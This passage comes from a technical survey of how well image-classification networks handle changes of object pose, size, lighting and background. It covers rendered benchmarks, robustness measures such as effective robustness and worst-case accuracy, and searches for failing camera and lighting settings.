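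Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that networks cope much better with changes of position and lighting colour than with changes of pose because of augmentation, the routine alteration of training images. Shifting a picture sideways imitates a change of position, and changing its colours imitates a coloured light. As Zhao and colleagues also noted, such alterations do not show an object from a new side. They also do not imitate the study's changes of size, where the object changes size but the background does not, because zooming into a photograph enlarges both. The hypothesis is plausible, but the study did not test it by training with and without each augmentation. It explains the background results less well, since a program can cut an object out of one photograph and paste it into another, although ordinary augmentation does not do so. Another possible explanation is that the ranges of position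 and colour were mild compared with the range of poses.

More pretraining data helped somewhat. Four of the architectures came in two versions, one pretrained on ImageNet's usual 1.2 million images and one on the 14 million of ImageNet-21k. The larger set reduced their mean gap from 20.3 to 17.6 points with fine-tuning and from 22.3 to 19.5 with linear evaluation, although the gap grew for one of the four pairs under each protocol. After fine-tuning, all eleven networks still lost more than 46 points when pose changed, including CLIP, a contrastive model pretrained on 400 million image–text pairs.

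### Whether varied training images close the gaps

If the networks fail on tilted objects because they learned only from upright ones, tilted training images should fix the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues first tested this by varying 5% to 95% of each training object's images. All the gaps shrank, but those for pose and size were still large when half of the images were varied.

They then varied only some of the training objects and showed the rest at canonical settings. One network, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned, had 81.7% accuracy on shifted objects when no training objects were varied. When 5% of the training objects appeared in shifted positions, accuracy on shifted test objects fell to 45.8%, and it returned to 81.9% only when 95% of the training objects were varied. At 5% variation, accuracy on objects at canonical settings stayed high, so the network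 had not forgotten the categories. The paper calls this overfitting. The network probably came to associate shifted images with the few objects it had seen shifted.

For pose, the same network gained much more from training. Accuracy on rotated objects rose from 37.5% with no variation to 68.4% with half of the objects varied and 73.8% with 95% varied, while canonical accuracy fell from 84.4% to 70.7%. The pose gap therefore went from 47 points to about −3, but about 14 points of that change came from the network getting worse at upright objects. Because a drop in canonical accuracy also narrows the gap, the gap needs to be read alongside both accuracies.

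Varying one factor during training also helped a little with the others, by 1 to 3 points on average when half of the objects varied. These gains were largest between position and lighting colour, while varying other factors did little for pose. But when all five factors varied together in training, pose gained the most.

The last experiment tested whether a network that has seen rotated chairs copes better with rotated lamps. Ibrahim and colleagues varied one factor in 27 randomly chosen categories and left the other 27 at canonical settings. After fine-tuning, accuracy on varied images was on average 50 points lower for the categories trained without variation than for the others, and 60 points lower when the factor was pose. They compare this with the mean gap of about 20 points after training without any variation, and conclude that partial variation makes matters worse. But the 20-point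 gap is between canonical and varied images, while the 50-point gap is between two groups of categories and so also grows when accuracy improves on the categories that were varied in training.

Varying the lighting colour of only some categories in training reduced accuracy on the others by at least about 29 points. Without varied training images, accuracy under changed lighting colour was about 79.5%. With them, the other categories scored 49.7 points below the varied ones, which cannot have exceeded 100%, so the others scored at most about 50%. The same calculation does not show harm for pose, because accuracy started at 32.7% and the varied categories had plenty of room to improve. The harm probably occurred because the models learned to use lighting colour as a shortcut. If only mugs and chairs appear under blue light in training, blue light becomes evidence for mugs and chairs. Categories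 whose names were very close in meaning to a varied category were harmed less, but for most categories similarity made no difference.

Bordes and colleagues obtained a partly similar result with PUG: Animals, whose 215,040 images cover every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds reached 80% accuracy on the other 14. Adding all 64 backgrounds for a few of the animals lowered accuracy on the remaining combinations, but training on every texture for at least ten animals improved accuracy on the others. Whether robustness carries over between categories therefore depends on the factor, and two studies are not enough to predict when it will.

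### Thirty-eight networks and a tilted fire engine

The networks in these experiments had learned the test categories from rendered images. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) instead tested 38 networks without further training, on 17 objects from ImageNet categories such as fire engine, park bench and hammerhead shark. They rotated each object around one axis at a time, against two photographs that suited the object and one plain grey background. The reference images showed the object within 10 degrees of upright, and all other angles counted as unusual.

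Every network did worse on the unusual poses, by 14.5 to 45.5 points and by 29.5 on average. Abbas and Deny kept only objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright, so a failure probably comes from the rotation and not from a poor 3D model. However, the drops were measured on only 17 objects, all of them easy to recognise when upright.

The best network was Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, trained on Google's JFT-300M image collection. A network with about a seventh of its parameters, trained by the same method on the same images, did no better than many networks trained on much less data, so size also mattered. SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, did not beat EfficientNet-L2. Architecture and whether training used labels made little difference.

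When the object was turned out of the image plane, accuracy was lowest at 90 degrees rather than 180. An out-of-plane rotation brings a new side of the object into view, such as the underside of the fire engine, while an in-plane rotation only turns the visible side, like tilting a cut-out on a page. For most networks, out-of-plane rotations were only slightly harder than in-plane ones.

Abbas and Deny also rotated whole images, background included. Most weaker networks were more accurate when the background behind the tilted object stayed upright, presumably because they could still use it as a clue. The best networks did better when the background turned with the object, and they were also the only ones that improved when a grey background replaced the photographs. A mismatch such as a tilted tractor in an upright field seems to reduce their accuracy. Noisy Student, whose training had included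 rotated pictures, was very robust to whole-image rotation but less so when only the object turned. This supports the idea that augmentation protects against the changes it imitates closely and much less against others.

Combining changes made all networks less accurate. Turning an object around three axes at once lowered accuracy by 6 to 16.5 points more than turning it around one, and changing its size as well brought the total loss to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. A simple model that multiplies the probabilities of being right after each change alone predicted most of these results. For example, if a network is right on 80% of resized objects and 70% of rotated ones, the model predicts that it will be right on 56% of objects with both changes. These tests used a grey background. The model would not have fitted the results from Zhao and colleagues' photographs, in which an unusual pose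 and an unusual context together lowered accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects.

As a check on real objects, Abbas and Deny used about 10,000 frames from Common Objects in 3D, a collection of videos in which people walk around everyday things. Accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same ten categories. People walking around a bench film it from many sides but never from underneath, so this smaller drop may be due more to the limited views in the videos than to the absence of rendering.

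### Following the same object through a change

A gap in percentage points can mislead because a network that starts with low accuracy has few points to lose, as was the case with MAE. The same is true of CLIP in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues. Zero-shot CLIP dropped from 30.1% on canonical images to 16.0% on varied poses, a loss of 14 points, while the fine-tuned version lost 51. The losses are much closer as a share of starting accuracy, at 47% and 62%.

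Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, propose a measure that starts from each network's successes. They render a scene at a reference setting and keep it if the network is right. Then they change one parameter and check whether the network is still right about the same scene. The proportion of correct conserved predictions is

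conserved(x) = (scenes correct both at the reference and at x) / (scenes correct at the reference).

Suppose two networks are each tested on 200 scenes. Network A gets 160 right at the reference setting. After the camera moves overhead, it still gets 96 of those right, along with 4 it had previously got wrong. Network B gets 60 right at the reference setting. From overhead, it still gets 30 of those right, along with 3 it had previously got wrong.

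| | Accuracy at reference | Accuracy from above | Gap | Predictions conserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 80% | 50% | −30 | 96/160 = 60% |
| Network B | 30% | 16.5% | −13.5 | 30/60 = 50% |

The gap makes B look more robust, although B loses half of the scenes it first got right and A loses only 40%. The conserved share also excludes scenes that a network gets wrong from the start, perhaps because the rendering looks artificial. This matters when two networks differ in how well they handle rendered images in general.

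The conserved share still tends to favor the weaker network, because A is judged on 160 scenes and B on only its 60 best, which are probably easier. Counting only scenes that both networks get right at the reference would remove this advantage. Ruiz and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing easy objects and easy reference settings. In their test of object size, the largest networks of the two families they compared had the right label among their top five predictions in 93.8% and 90.5% of reference scenes.

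Those families were ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, and Swin, a transformer. The comparison used five pairs of networks, each closely matched in size and ImageNet accuracy. The 272,000 images showed 92 objects in a rendered kitchen under 27 kinds of lighting. ConvNeXt preserved more predictions on average when the object or the camera turned, and in most sizes when the object shrank. Swin did better when another object hid most of the target. When the camera moved from 45 degrees to directly overhead, the best ConvNeXt kept about 73% of its correct answers. Larger networks and more pretraining data improved robustness in both families. The differences between them were mostly modest and sometimes reversed for a particular size or angle, which fits the finding of Zhao and colleagues that neither type is clearly more robust.

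### PUG: ImageNet and MAPS

PUG: ImageNet covers more categories than any of these sets. Bordes and colleagues used the Unreal Engine, a program for making video games, to render 88,328 images of 724 objects from 151 ImageNet categories, changing one factor at a time. Networks that already classify ImageNet categories can be tested without further training. Some results for four of the eleven models appear below. Yaw turns the object around its vertical axis, and roll turns it around another of the three axes.

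| Model | ImageNet | Object yaw | Object roll | Size | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 38.0% | 22.9% | 35.7% | 29.5% | 13.6% |
| ViT-Large | 85.8% | 52.4% | 28.4% | 46.4% | 34.6% | 8.9% |
| Swin | 83.6% | 56.9% | 34.2% | 52.9% | 42.0% | 19.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L14 | 72.8% | 51.8% | 26.4% | 50.6% | 33.0% | 4.3% |

These figures are accuracies with no accuracy at the reference setting to compare them with, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall from ImageNet comes from the factor and how much from the rendering or from poor 3D models. According to the dataset's documentation, the quality of the objects varies considerably. Differences between columns are more informative. Bordes and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on any factor. With eleven models, however, a correlation has to reach about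 0.6 to be significant at the 5% level, so there could still be a moderate relationship.

Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) present the newest large set in *MAPS*. It has 2,618 objects from 560 ImageNet categories and nine continuous factors for the camera, lighting and background colour. To check that each 3D model was usable, they ran the kind of search that Madan and colleagues used to find errors, but looked for a setting at which a network recognised the object. One transformer recognised 2,605 of the objects at some setting. All three networks failed to recognise five objects in this check, most of them long ones, such as trains, that took up very few pixels. The transformer recognised these five too when the camera was moved closer.

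Galella and colleagues varied all nine factors at once in their evaluation. They rendered 5,000 images per object rather than a full grid, choosing the settings by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each factor's range into 5,000 equal slices and uses each slice once. To separate the factors' effects, they fitted a regression for each object and network that predicted the margin from the nine factors. The margin is the network's score for the correct category minus its highest score for any other, so a positive margin is a correct answer. Each factor's coefficient shows how strongly it affects the margin.

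Camera distance and elevation were among the three strongest factors for all 20 networks, whatever their ImageNet accuracy. Margins fell steeply at very high and very low elevations. Two networks with matching accuracy, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, differed clearly in their sensitivity to background saturation and light power. All 20 networks were trained only on the standard ImageNet set, so these results do not cover the image–text models that now reach 88% on ObjectNet.

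Other work applies the design to different tasks. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) examines how well the features of frozen vision models encode viewing direction, and re-renders identical camera views with only the shapes, light, colours or floor changed. *SynDORBench* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images under controlled distance, lighting and viewpoint. It balances the values of each factor separately, so some combinations may appear more often than others.

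### How the canonical value and the grid shape the result

Each of these scores is an average over a grid or a random sample, and the people who built the set chose its range and spacing. Those choices can change how harmful a factor appears. Lighting was the least harmful factor in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, the most harmful for all eleven models on PUG: ImageNet, and less harmful than the camera in MAPS. The three sets vary different properties of lighting, and a change of intensity can hide an object's outline, which stays visible when only the hue changes.

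The range has the same influence within a single factor. Suppose a network recognises a mug whenever it is at least half its canonical width, and never below that. The gap is zero on a grid of sizes from 50% to 100%, but 37.5 points on a grid from 20% to 100%. In MAPS, the camera distance runs from 1 to 8, so an object that fills a 224-pixel image at the near end is about 28 pixels wide at the far end. Galella and colleagues attribute the strong effect of distance to a shortage of such views in ImageNet. Lack of detail is another explanation, and a narrower range would probably have moved distance down the list.

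The spacing of the tested values determines how much each one counts toward average accuracy. With equal steps around a full circle, a bus on its roof counts as much as a bus seen from the side. Abbas and Deny would have reported smaller drops in accuracy if they had stopped rotating objects at 45 degrees.

The gap is measured from the score at the canonical value. Ibrahim and colleagues write that they chose theirs arbitrarily, but they then trained their networks on it, which would have made any value a favourable one. Ruiz and colleagues deliberately picked the easiest setting. An easy reference gives many correct predictions to track as the factor changes, but it also makes the measured drop from each change as large as possible.

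The canonical values of the other factors also affect the result. Suppose rotation halves the accuracy of a network that follows the product model of Abbas and Deny. With objects at a comfortable size, accuracy might fall from 80% to 40%, a gap of 40 points, while with small objects it might fall from 40% to 20%, a gap of 20. The conserved share is 50% in both cases because the two changes act independently. If they do not, as in the photographs of Zhao and colleagues, neither the gap nor the conserved share at one canonical setting can be used to predict the effect of rotation at others, and the researcher has to render the combinations.

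## What an average over curated images reveals and hides

Every test set so far summarises a model by its average accuracy over planned images. That average estimates how often the model would be right on new images whose scene parameters come from the same distribution q. For a shop that recognises products in its customers' photographs, this is the most useful number, provided that q resembles the distribution of scene parameters in those photographs.

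The sampling error is also easy to calculate. An accuracy a measured on n independent images has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n), or 0.3 points for 90% accuracy on 10,000 images. Comparisons between models are even more precise because every model gets the same images. Suppose two models score 91% and 90% on the same 10,000 images. Only the first model is right on 300 of them, and only the second is right on 200. The difference in accuracy depends only on those 500 images, so its standard error is about √500/10,000, or 0.22 points. If each model had its own 10,000 images, as in an adversarial search, the standard error would be 0.41 points.

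These formulas assume that the images are independent, but a hundred renderings of one kettle are not. How much information the extra renderings add depends on how a model's errors are spread across objects.

### Two models with 90% average accuracy

Two models can have the same average accuracy and very different worst-case accuracies. Suppose one model gets 10% of objects wrong from every viewpoint and the rest right from every viewpoint, while another gets every object wrong from 10% of viewpoints. Both average 90%, but worst-case accuracy, the share of objects a model gets right from every viewpoint, is 90% for the first and 0% for the second. Testing on more images would not separate the two averages.

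In any rendered set with many views per object, the results for individual objects distinguish the scattered model from the concentrated one, but the overall average discards this information. With 100 objects and 100 random views of each, the standard error of the scattered model's average is 0.3 points. The concentrated model's is 3 points, because all 100 views of an object give the same result, so the test amounts to 100 observations. A researcher who treated the 10,000 images as independent would understate this error tenfold.

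A model with lower worst-case accuracy can sometimes be the better one to use. A robot that can walk around an object could take a majority vote over three views. If the scattered model's errors at those views are independent, the vote is right 97.2% of the time, while the concentrated model stays at 90%. But the scattered model fails on every object in some position, which matters if the camera is fixed or somebody else chooses how the object faces it.

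### Accuracy on the line

A model's average accuracy on one test set is often a good predictor of its average on another. For the ordinary classifiers that Taori and colleagues tested, ImageNet accuracy almost perfectly predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy, which was lower. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern much more widely, testing over 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on images like its training images against its accuracy on a shifted test set.

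The points usually fell close to a straight line when both axes used a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range so that a step from 98% to 99% is longer than one from 50% to 51%. R² is the fraction of the variation that a line accounts for, so an R² of 1 means all of it.

| Shift | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite photographs, later years and worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
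| Rendered household objects, changed light and texture (pose estimation) | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, changing a network's size, training time or number of training images moved the network along the line relating the two accuracies, but not off it. Older theory only limits the difference between the two accuracies to some measure of distance between the two distributions. That leaves a wide range of possible values and gives no reason to expect such regularity.

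The linear trend also has exceptions. In Camelyon17, models detect tumours in patches of tissue and are tested on images from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. The trend also did not hold for some synthetic changes, such as Gaussian noise added to the pixels.

The satellite result is especially relevant to worst-case measurement because its shifted score was accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. Ordinary accuracy can therefore predict a minimum over a handful of large groups. This does not show that it can predict a minimum over thousands of viewpoints of one object, where a single error decides the result. The concentrated and scattered models would fall at the same point on a plot of averages.

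### Effective robustness

If better models do better everywhere, a higher score on ObjectNet may only mean that the model is better in general. Taori and colleagues therefore subtract the score that a model's ordinary accuracy predicts. They define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is a trend fitted to ordinary ImageNet classifiers. For ObjectNet, acc₁ counts only ImageNet pictures from the shared categories. They fit the line on a logit scale, which has nearly the same effect as the probit.

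Two of their hypothetical models show why the subtraction matters. The third column below uses an invented line, logit(β(x)) = logit(x) − 0.5, where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)).

| | Standard accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 70.8% | 75% | +4.2 points |
| Second model | 90% | 84.5% | 76% | −8.5 points |

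The second model is more accurate on the shifted images, but less accurate than a model of its standard should be.

Measured values of effective robustness were small in 2020. Noisy Student lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 where the line predicted a loss of 8.6, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points. CLIP was the first large exception. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2 and CLIP models about 6. For models with the same ImageNet accuracy, this difference is an effective robustness of about 6 points.

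Positive effective robustness does not by itself make a model worth using. Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in a model's shifted accuracy after a treatment meant to make it robust. Training against pixel noise gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one of their worst-frame video tests. But for ResNet-50 networks, the same kind of training lowered worst-frame accuracy by 8.5 points on average. Their effective robustness was still positive because they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that the line predicted an even lower score.

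Effective robustness corrects for general ability, but it is still a difference between averages. It does not depend on how errors are spread over objects, so it is the same for the concentrated and scattered models.

### When training data may resemble the test

A model can also score above the line because its training data included images like those in the test. Web collections, for example, may contain images like ObjectNet's.

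Fang and colleagues examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the training captions, the text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. CLIP models trained on these images and their text were roughly as robust as ordinary classifiers with the same ImageNet accuracy. In the reverse experiment, they took captioned Flickr images, turned the captions into category labels by simple word matching, and trained a classifier without a language model. It performed as well as CLIP trained on the same images. Earlier work had found that models trained on random subsets of a training set have the same effective robustness as models trained on the whole set.

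Fang and colleagues conclude that the more diverse training distribution is the main cause. The evidence against captions as the cause is good, although the best caption-trained model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and 9.1% on ObjectNet. But diversity could help in two ways. A model may learn features from varied images that also work on unfamiliar views, or the training images may already include the test's kind of view, in which case the test no longer measures how the model handles unfamiliar ones.

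Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the narrowest version of the second explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They measured how similar two images were by the angle between the lists of numbers that a CLIP network assigns to them. Of the drawings in the ImageNet-Sketch test set, 3.1% had a near-duplicate in the web collection LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% that had one in ImageNet's training set. CLIP recognised 35% of the drawings that had no similar training image and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

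They then retrained CLIP without the suspect images. The baseline training set combined 200 million LAION images with ImageNet's training images. For each test image, they found its nearest neighbour in ImageNet and deleted every LAION image that was closer to the test image than that neighbour. The table gives accuracy on each test set before and after they deleted the LAION images too close to that set.

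| Test set | Images deleted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 139,000 | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| ObjectNet | 266,000 | 44.0% | 43.7% |

The model retrained for ImageNet-Sketch had 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet. At that accuracy, the trend line predicts about 14% on the drawings, so the model's effective robustness was still about 31 points. Deleting the closest images had reduced it by only 5.4 points. Near-copies clearly help CLIP with drawings but explain little of its advantage.

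For ObjectNet, the loss of 0.3 points is too small to interpret. The models retrained after deletions aimed at the other test sets scored between 44.1% and 45.3% on ObjectNet, all slightly above the baseline, so retraining alone seems to move the score by about a point. There was also little to delete, because ObjectNet's images were about as close to ImageNet as to LAION. That may reflect the similarity measure more than the data. If CLIP assigns similar numbers to an upright chair and a chair on its side, an upright chair in ImageNet counts as a close neighbour of a tilted one in ObjectNet, and the deletions miss the tilted chairs they should remove.

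The deletions also removed only close matches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that a model trained without drawings of dogs was still trained on drawings of cats, and might combine these with photographs of dogs. Similarly, a model trained without images of tilted chairs may still have been trained on images of tilted lamps. Later work removed whole kinds of image. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes CLIP models retrained on only the natural photographs in LAION. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compares mixtures of styles, and reports that models generalised better when trained on diverse styles than on only natural images or a few styles. This supports the idea that models learn something transferable from variety, but the evidence concerns styles such as drawings, not viewpoints.

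Older test sets have become less informative. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, observe that web collections already contain the blur and compression damage that an earlier benchmark used as unfamiliar distortions, so a high score on it no longer shows whether a model copes with new distortions or was trained on the old ones. *LAION-C* introduces six new distortions meant to be rare even on the web, and tests people on them for comparison. An equivalent test for viewpoints would need views that people rarely photograph.

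The rise in ObjectNet accuracy from 29% to 88% therefore shows that models have become better at recognizing objects in pictures like ObjectNet's, whatever the cause. It is weaker evidence of invariance, which means that a model gives the same answer when only the viewpoint changes. Testing invariance directly requires several views of the same object.

### Backgrounds, by mean and by minimum

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020), an early study, measured the effect of background changes using both average accuracy and worst-case search. It grouped ImageNet categories into nine broad classes, such as dog, vehicle and insect, with 450 test images each. A program cut out the object in each image and pasted it onto the background of another. The ResNet-50 in the table was trained on all the ImageNet images in these classes.

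| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9% |
| Object on a black background | 84.1% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% |

Cutting and pasting lowers accuracy by 6.4 points even when the background suits the object. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure the effect of backgrounds as the difference between the second and last rows, which is 14.3 points. It ranged from 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and tended to be smaller for more accurate ones. A black background is itself unusual, so it is not a neutral reference. *How Far Is Too Far?* uses three plain settings as controls: black, white, and random noise with a natural balance of coarse and fine detail.

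To measure the worst case, Xiao and colleagues checked whether any available background would make the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. At least one did for 87.5% of the objects, which the published abstract rounds to 88%. Worst-case accuracy over these backgrounds is therefore at most 12.5%. It may be lower, because the 87.5% leaves out objects that the classifier mistook only for some third class.

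Xiao and colleagues do not name the network behind the 87.5%, though their detailed example uses the ResNet-50 from the table. If it is the same network, the two scores show how its errors are spread. Worst-case accuracy would be about 76% if the errors were confined to particular objects, as in the concentrated model, and close to zero if they were spread evenly over all objects. The result is much closer to the scattered model, which means that most objects are recognisable on most backgrounds but most also have a background on which they fail.

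A few backgrounds cause many of the errors. The most effective insect background made the network classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects, and all the insect backgrounds together did so for 66.6%. A search could find these few backgrounds quickly, but they have little effect on the average.

The worst-case figure lacks the control that the average has. Xiao and colleagues did not count how many objects fail on some background from their own class, so rough edges from the cutting may have caused some of the 87.5%. This problem is limited because a failure counts only when the model predicts the background's class, and there is no particular reason for a rough edge to make it predict an insect. The figure also depends on how many backgrounds they tried. *ObjectCompose* (2024) replaces such a fixed list with an image generator, changing the text prompt to produce varied natural backgrounds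 and optimising the generator's internal variables to produce adversarial ones.

### ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A also takes its images from an existing pool, but keeps only those on which one type of network failed. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded labelled photographs for 200 ImageNet categories and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the right category more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx, at most 15 times. Then they picked clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, these three steps reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925, then 1,452, and finally 80.

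The complete set has 7,500 images, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy at about 90%. ResNet-50 fails on nearly all of them because they were selected for that reason, so its score is not a meaningful estimate of its accuracy. Filtering with ResNet-50 removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs, which gives a better idea of how the model performs on the unfiltered pool.

Results for networks that took no part in the filtering are more informative. One of these, DenseNet-121, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A, while ordinary classifiers typically reach at least 90% on normal pictures of the same categories. If two networks of similar ability made independent errors, the second would do about as well on the first one's failures as on any other pictures. DenseNet-121 therefore evidently shares many weaknesses with the network used for filtering.

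But the filter distorts comparisons between models. Taori and colleagues found that the trend relating ImageNet-A accuracy to ImageNet accuracy bends at ResNet-50's accuracy. Weaker models scored near chance on ImageNet-A, and for stronger ones each additional point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Test sets collected without a filter did not show such rapid improvement. Part of it presumably reflects later models making different mistakes from ResNet-50, which is easier than making few mistakes. ImageNet-A scores also vary between models that are similar by other measures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared two CLIP models of the same design, trained on different web collections, which scored 63.4% and 62.9% on ImageNet but 31.4% and 21.6% on ImageNet-A.

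The filter used to build ImageNet-A removed nearly all easy pictures, so a model's score does not estimate its expected accuracy. The pictures were not chosen by searching against the model being tested, so the ones that model finds hardest may be missing. Because nobody controlled the scene parameters, a failure does not show which angle or background caused it.

### Scores between the mean and the minimum

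Several scores lie between average and worst-case accuracy. Most of them depend only on p(o), the fraction of viewpoints at which a model gets object o wrong. For the concentrated model, p(o) is 1 for a tenth of the objects and 0 for the rest. For the scattered model, it is 0.1 for every object.

**Worst-group accuracy** is the lowest average among groups that the evaluator chooses, such as the regions in the satellite test. The choice of groups can reverse the models' ranking. If each object is a group, the concentrated model scores 0% and the scattered model 90%, which reverses their order by worst-case accuracy. If each viewpoint is a group, the concentrated model scores 90%. The scattered model also scores 90% if different objects fail at different viewpoints, but 0% if they all fail at the same ones. Grouping by viewpoint would therefore reveal that a model fails on every object seen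 from below, but would miss failures at viewpoints that differ from object to object.

**A quantile over viewpoints** discards a fixed share of each object's worst views and scores the worst that remains. **Probabilistic robustness**, from *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, requires a model to be right on all but a tolerated share α of changes. When answers are either right or wrong, both measures give the share of objects whose failure rate p(o) is at most α. The concentrated model scores 90% at any tolerance below 100%, while the scattered model scores 0% at a tolerance of 9% and 100% at 10%. A small change in α can therefore reverse which model scores higher, so a single tolerance is a poor basis for ranking them.

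A gradual penalty avoids this jump. For right-or-wrong answers, one of the losses in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* amounts to min(p(o)/α, 1). An object's score falls in proportion to its failure rate p(o) and is zero once that rate reaches α. With α at 20%, the scattered model scores 50%. Setting α to 100% gives average accuracy, and the score approaches worst-case accuracy as α approaches zero.

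*Probabilistically Robust Learning* credits **the q-norm of the loss** to Rice and colleagues (2021). To compute it, we raise the loss at each viewpoint to a power r (q already denotes a distribution here), average over viewpoints, and take the r-th root. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, an object's norm is p(o)^(1/r). This is the ordinary error rate at r = 1, and it approaches 1 as r grows for any object with p(o) above zero. For the scattered model, it is 0.1^(1/2) = 0.316 at r = 2 and 0.794 at r = 10. Subtracting the mean norm from 1 gives a score comparable with accuracy.

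| Score | Concentrated model | Scattered model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Worst group, one group per object | 0% | 90% |
| Probabilistic robustness, 5% tolerance | 90% | 0% |
| Probabilistic robustness, 10% tolerance | 90% | 100% |
| Gradual penalty, α = 20% | 90% | 50% |
| 1 − norm, r = 2 | 90% | 68% |
| 1 − norm, r = 10 | 90% | 21% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 90% | 0% |

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* objects that the norm is hard to compute during training and that the power has no clear meaning. The second objection also applies to evaluation. An engineer can defend or reject a tolerance of 5%, but not a power of r = 10. At that power, an object that fails at one viewpoint in a thousand loses half its credit, which few people would guess from the formula.

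*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* claims that learning to be right on most changes takes no more examples than ordinary learning, while learning to be right on all of them can take arbitrarily many. If this holds in practice, probabilistic robustness has an advantage for training too.

Publishing the distribution of p(o) over objects is better than reporting any single score, because readers can then apply whatever tolerance suits their use. Rendered sets such as MAPS, which has 5,000 images per object, already contain the necessary data, but only for their own mixture of camera, lighting and background changes.

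Ruling out rare failures takes thousands of random views per object, so the number of views limits how small a tolerance can be. A search that learns from the model's answers is most useful for finding these rare failures.

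## Searching camera, pose and lighting settings for failures

A search for rare failures needs a measure of how close it is to finding one. The right-or-wrong score c(o, v) doesn't provide this, because it stays at 1 until the search finds a failure. Most searches therefore use a graded score, usually the probability that the model gives to the correct category. If moving the camera lowers this probability from 90% to 60%, the answer is still right, but moving further in the same direction may make it wrong.

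A typical search works as follows:

1. Set an allowed range for every scene parameter. Together, these ranges define V.
2. Choose one or more starting settings in V and render the object at each of them.
3. Run the model on the images. If it gives a wrong answer, record the setting and stop.
4. Otherwise, use the scores so far to propose new settings in V, render them and return to step 3.
5. Give up when the budget, a fixed number of images or steps, runs out.

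Some searches are targeted, which means that they only count one particular wrong answer as a success, such as "fireboat" for a fire engine.

### Five ways to propose the next setting

Search methods differ mainly in step 4. Random sampling draws each setting without using the earlier scores. It needs only the model's answers and cannot get stuck in a local optimum, but it easily misses small failing regions, as the kettle example showed. Grid search tries every combination of evenly spaced values. It will find any failing region wider than the spacing, but it quickly becomes impractical as parameters are added.

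Gradient methods use the scores to choose a direction. Let L be the model's loss, which rises as the probability of the correct category falls. Finite differences estimate the slope of L for each parameter vᵢ by rendering the object slightly to either side of its current value:

∂L/∂vᵢ ≈ [ L(vᵢ + h/2) − L(vᵢ − h/2) ] / h.

The search then moves all the parameters a small step uphill. This works with any renderer, but each step takes two images per parameter.

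A differentiable renderer gives all the slopes at once through the chain rule. With I = R(o, v) for the image,

∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂I) (∂I/∂v).

Computing ∂L/∂I requires access to the model's internal weights, and computing ∂I/∂v requires a renderer whose output changes smoothly. Ordinary renderers give each pixel the colour of the nearest surface, so the colour jumps when the edge of an object crosses the pixel, and the derivative does not capture the jump. Some differentiable renderers smooth over these jumps, which makes their gradients approximate. Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 24 papers that describe attacks of this kind in *RenderBender*. Fifteen changed an object's texture, but only five changed its pose, two the lighting and one the camera. Hull, Wang and colleagues attribute the shortage of lighting attacks to a lack of tools that control light realistically across a whole scene.

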